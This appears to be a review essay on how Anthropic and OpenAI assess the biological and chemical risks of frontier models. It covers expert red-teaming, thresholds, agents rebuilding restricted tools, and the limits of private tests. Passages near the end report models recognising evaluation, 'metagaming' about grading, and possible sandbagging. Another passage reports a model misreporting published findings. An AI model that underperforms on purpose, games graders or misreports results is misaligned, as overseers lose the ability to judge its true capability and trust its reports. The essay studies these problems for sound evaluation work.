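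The automated tests for CB-2 use unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In one, the model predicts how well RNA sequences will perform in an experiment and designs better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 skilled people since 2018. All four models scored above the 75th percentile of that group on average, and single attempts by the three newest beat the group's best performer on at least one measure. Anthropic regards this as an early warning that can't settle the question by itself, so the decisions depended mostly on other evidence.

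For Mythos Preview, that evidence was mainly red-teaming. More than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide). The median was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic had decided to take CB-2 seriously if at least a third of the specialists, and no fewer than three, gave a 4. If a third of all such specialists would give a 4, the chance that nobody on a panel of twelve did so would be less than 1%. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model was below this mark, provided that the specialists could recognise world-class help.

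Anthropic also asked biologists with PhDs to write a plan for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable result at fewer than 1.8 errors. The improvement is hard to measure precisely because people using Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 errors. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, so differences of about one error may reflect the conditions more than the model.

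In June the evidence conflicted. Anthropic got its strongest sign of CB-2 ability from a defensive planning exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the teams included experts in plant disease. Two of the three teams without such experts beat all the teams that had them. The teams took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

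Anthropic infers that the model cancelled out the experts' advantage, but six teams are too few to establish this. If all six were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, and they might sometimes do so even if experts were usually better. The card also doesn't describe any teams that worked without the model, so it's unclear how large the experts' advantage would otherwise have been.

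Red-teamers, however, found that Mythos 5 rarely had original ideas, preferred complicated designs to simple ones and recovered badly from its mistakes. It often noticed a scientific flaw in a request and carried out the request anyway. Li and Ho reported a similar gap between noticing and acting in data analysis. Anthropic also gave less weight to high test scores because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-specified tasks. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but it still restricted access to advanced biology abilities in Fable 5, the version for general release. Vetted researchers can apply for access to those abilities.

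Anthropic's decision on Opus 5 had the weakest support. The company ran no red-teaming or trials, reasoning that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5. Yet Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated tests, so Anthropic needed other evidence that Opus 5 was weaker. It describes only one example in detail, a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first try and none on its second, because it got stuck checking its own work.

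Three runs are very little evidence for a general ranking. Yet Anthropic relied on the ranking when it skipped the human tests and released Opus 5 without the extra biology restrictions it had put on Fable 5.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic brought back human testers. Biologists again gave a median rating of 2, and those who had tried both models rated it no higher than Mythos 5. In a repeat of the planning exercise with five teams, the expert teams did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. Anthropic again cited weak ideas and poor judgement as reasons the model fell short of CB-2. It added that the model gave unjustifiably precise estimates and sometimes misreported what published studies had found. Even so, Anthropic kept the expanded restrictions.

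### Objections to the Mythos 5.1 decision

Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but criticised how much the decision depended on the opinions of a few people. They thought fewer than ten experts might have taken part in the human evaluations, with only three rating the model's help with chemistry. Two of those three compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. If a third of all qualified chemists would have given the model a 4, a panel of three would include none of them 30% of the time. The chemistry ratings therefore provide much weaker reassurance than the larger panel's ratings did for Mythos Preview.

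The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated the model on the RNA task. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, and the reviewers estimated that this time was worth 2 to 10 times as much as the computing the model was allowed. This is a fair criticism of the score, but it probably doesn't undermine the decision, because Mythos 5.1 already matched the top people on this task and Anthropic had decided that such a result wasn't enough to cross CB-2. Anthropic also ran a version with a 24-hour limit and twice the computing allowance, and let the model study earlier attempts.

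Their most practical objection was that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk before release, although outsiders had assessed other risks. They proposed giving an assessor all the confidential evidence and letting the assessor publish conclusions. SecureBio has done something similar for one of Anthropic's broader risk reports.

Another commentator on the same system card explained that the decisions had come to rest on impressions because models keep saturating the formal tests and the remaining tests aren't very precise. Anthropic's results support this. On an automated DNA-design test with ten targets, Opus 5 succeeded with seven, Mythos 5 with two and Mythos 5.1 with one, even though Anthropic considers Opus 5 the weakest of the three in this area. The grading may reject sound designs and accept ones that wouldn't work, and Anthropic plans to drop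 the test. The commentator was willing to trust Anthropic's judgement but thought a method that depends on a developer's good faith was a poor basis for regulation.

The review calls for new automated tests, but it would be hard to use these to measure the weaknesses that Anthropic cites, because a program that can check a predicted RNA score can't easily tell an original idea from a foolish one. People find this hard too. The researchers who compared proposals for Baig and colleagues initially agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Adding more experts, and graders who don't work for Anthropic, would improve the evidence sooner than creating another benchmark.

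### OpenAI's reasoning

OpenAI is similarly cautious about abilities it can't rule out. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as "High" capability in biological and chemical risk, and describes safeguards for that level.

OpenAI looked more closely at GPT-6.2's ability to produce original ideas. Turner quotes the system card on a pilot in which two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get sensitive, unpublished ideas from GPT-6.2 Astra. They reported that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and had trouble combining known concepts into new ones. Anthropic's red-teamers found much the same weakness in Claude, which makes both findings more believable.

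However, the two companies tested different kinds of user. OpenAI's experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone with no specialist knowledge who was looking for a dangerous idea. That is a sensible test of what such a person might get, but a specialist who guided the model step by step might get more, and CB-2 is about well-resourced teams. Anthropic's red-teamers did guide the model, so their results are more informative about the threat from such teams.

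OpenAI set no threshold for its simulated laboratory project, so a high score would not have triggered any particular response. Anthropic set thresholds for its automated tests, but has since concluded that passing them isn't decisive. Both companies therefore rely heavily on judgements they make after seeing the results.

### Can agents rebuild restricted tools?

Biologists also use specialised AI tools, for example to design proteins. Some developers keep a tool's code private, either to sell access or because the tool is dual-use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, worked with SecureBio to find out whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from published descriptions.

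*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could rebuild a tool from either the abstract or the full text of a paper about it. The agents also had the tool's training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours. Each agent had three attempts with the abstract and three with the full text. The score was the rebuilt tool's result on one measure, as a percentage of the original's.

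The agents came close to or beat the original on the simplest of the three tools, whose code is private. Given the full paper, the best agent averaged 109.5% on a moderately complex protein-design tool, and the weakest averaged 76.7%. No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on it, but only by returning known protein structures. That tool's original training code scored zero when Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran it for 12 hours, so the time limit may have made the task impossible.

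An agent could score 100% without copying the whole tool. For the simplest tool, the score was the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, and it did not measure whether they would be useful. The agents may also have remembered parts of the protein-design tool, whose code is public. A model judge found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts.

The study still weakens the case for relying on keeping code secret. An average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool. Having the full paper helped agents only modestly on one tool and not clearly on the others, so publishing just a summary may not offer much protection. However, the agents received the training data, which someone outside the study might not be able to get, so Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest exploring controls on data. They didn't test how well agents would do without the data, so the study doesn't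 show how much such controls could achieve.

Biosecurity researchers used to worry that chatbots would help beginners and that specialised tools would help experts. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents undermine this division, because an agent that can build or modify a specialised tool could make some of an expert's methods available to people who couldn't have built the tool themselves.

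### Why a low score may be wrong

Refusals make a model look less able than it is. Muthupandiyan and colleagues wanted to include Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task, so their results may understate what the strongest agents could do. The usual solution is to test a version without safeguards. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an unreleased model with the biological content filter switched off. The model beat all the human expert scores on knowledge tests, and its results on longer tasks, including ABC-Bench, were strong but less conclusive.

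Removing safeguards can cause a different error. Anthropic suspects that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the released model, and says this modestly reduced its confidence in the result. Poor judgement was one of Anthropic's main reasons for deciding that the model fell short of CB-2, so this error would make the model look safer than it is. However, Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the released version.

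Refusals are still worth measuring separately, because they show how well the safeguards work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. The best models on that test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. If a developer combined ability and refusals in one score, it couldn't tell a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has it but usually refuses to answer.

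**Weak elicitation** is harder to detect, because evaluators can't tell from a low score whether a better harness would have raised it. After publishing results for Opus 4.8, Anthropic discovered that faulty tool calls had slightly lowered the model's scores. In the invented example above, however, if poor elicitation made 40% of dangerous models fail instead of 5%, a model that failed would have a 6% chance of being dangerous rather than 0.8%.

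A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave more carefully than usual or deliberately do badly (sandbagging). Anthropic saw elevated awareness of testing in Opus 5, though less than in some other recent models, and its monitoring found no sandbagging. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes examples of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. Such reasoning doesn't prove that a model is hiding an ability, but it means a developer can't assume that a low score reflects honest effort, particularly if the model could underperform without leaving a sign in its written reasoning.

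Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding these errors. Developers have good reasons to keep dangerous questions and answers private, which also protects tests from contamination. OpenAI withheld the specific findings of its exercise with the pandemic experts because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. Readers can see the experts' verdict but can't judge whether the prompts were good or whether other specialists would agree.

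Private tests can contain errors. Anthropic stopped using one set of computational biology tasks after it became concerned about the instructions and the grading. Outsiders found many disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam when they could inspect it, but they can't check a private test this way.

Without revealing dangerous content, developers could publish much more about their methods, such as how many experts took part, how long they worked and what the grading rules were. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard called STREAM, to see which of these details developers include.

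### Do the tests overstate or understate the risk?

Anthropic gives the main argument for thinking that tests overstate the risk. It expects AI systems to do worse in real research than on tasks with clear instructions and quick grading, and finds that getting the best out of a model still takes expertise in both science and language models. The low completion rate in the Active Site trial supports the same conclusion for beginners, as does the caution about virology scores in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

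Righetti and colleagues think agents could get around restrictions that rely on specialised tools being too hard for non-experts to build, a danger that question-and-answer tests don't measure. Rodriguez and colleagues expect newer models to help beginners more than the 2025 models did. Anthropic also accepts that its automated tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive, so it thinks the tests could understate risk as well as overstate it.

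The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security specialists, and 70% believed AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years (cited in Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Because the figure combines present and future risk, it doesn't show how many specialists consider today's models dangerous.

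Much of the disagreement is about who would gain most from a model. Tests could overstate the danger from beginners and understate the danger from trained teams. Red-teaming results conflict on who gains most. Several specialists who tried Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. Chemistry testers found that users with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5. The chemistry finding is more persuasive because an expert can check whether the help was any good.

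Records of attempted misuse provide a different kind of evidence. Bettelheim and Owens report that between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function research, which enhances viruses to study their potential to cause pandemics. This research can be legitimate, and Anthropic found it hard to tell what the users intended.

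Anthropic sees the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are connected to substantial dual-use research and routinely get past its access controls, not as a sign that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. This evidence fits the worry about trained teams better than the worry about beginners. However, the five cases include only people whom Anthropic noticed, and they don't show whether the researchers could have made the same progress without Claude.
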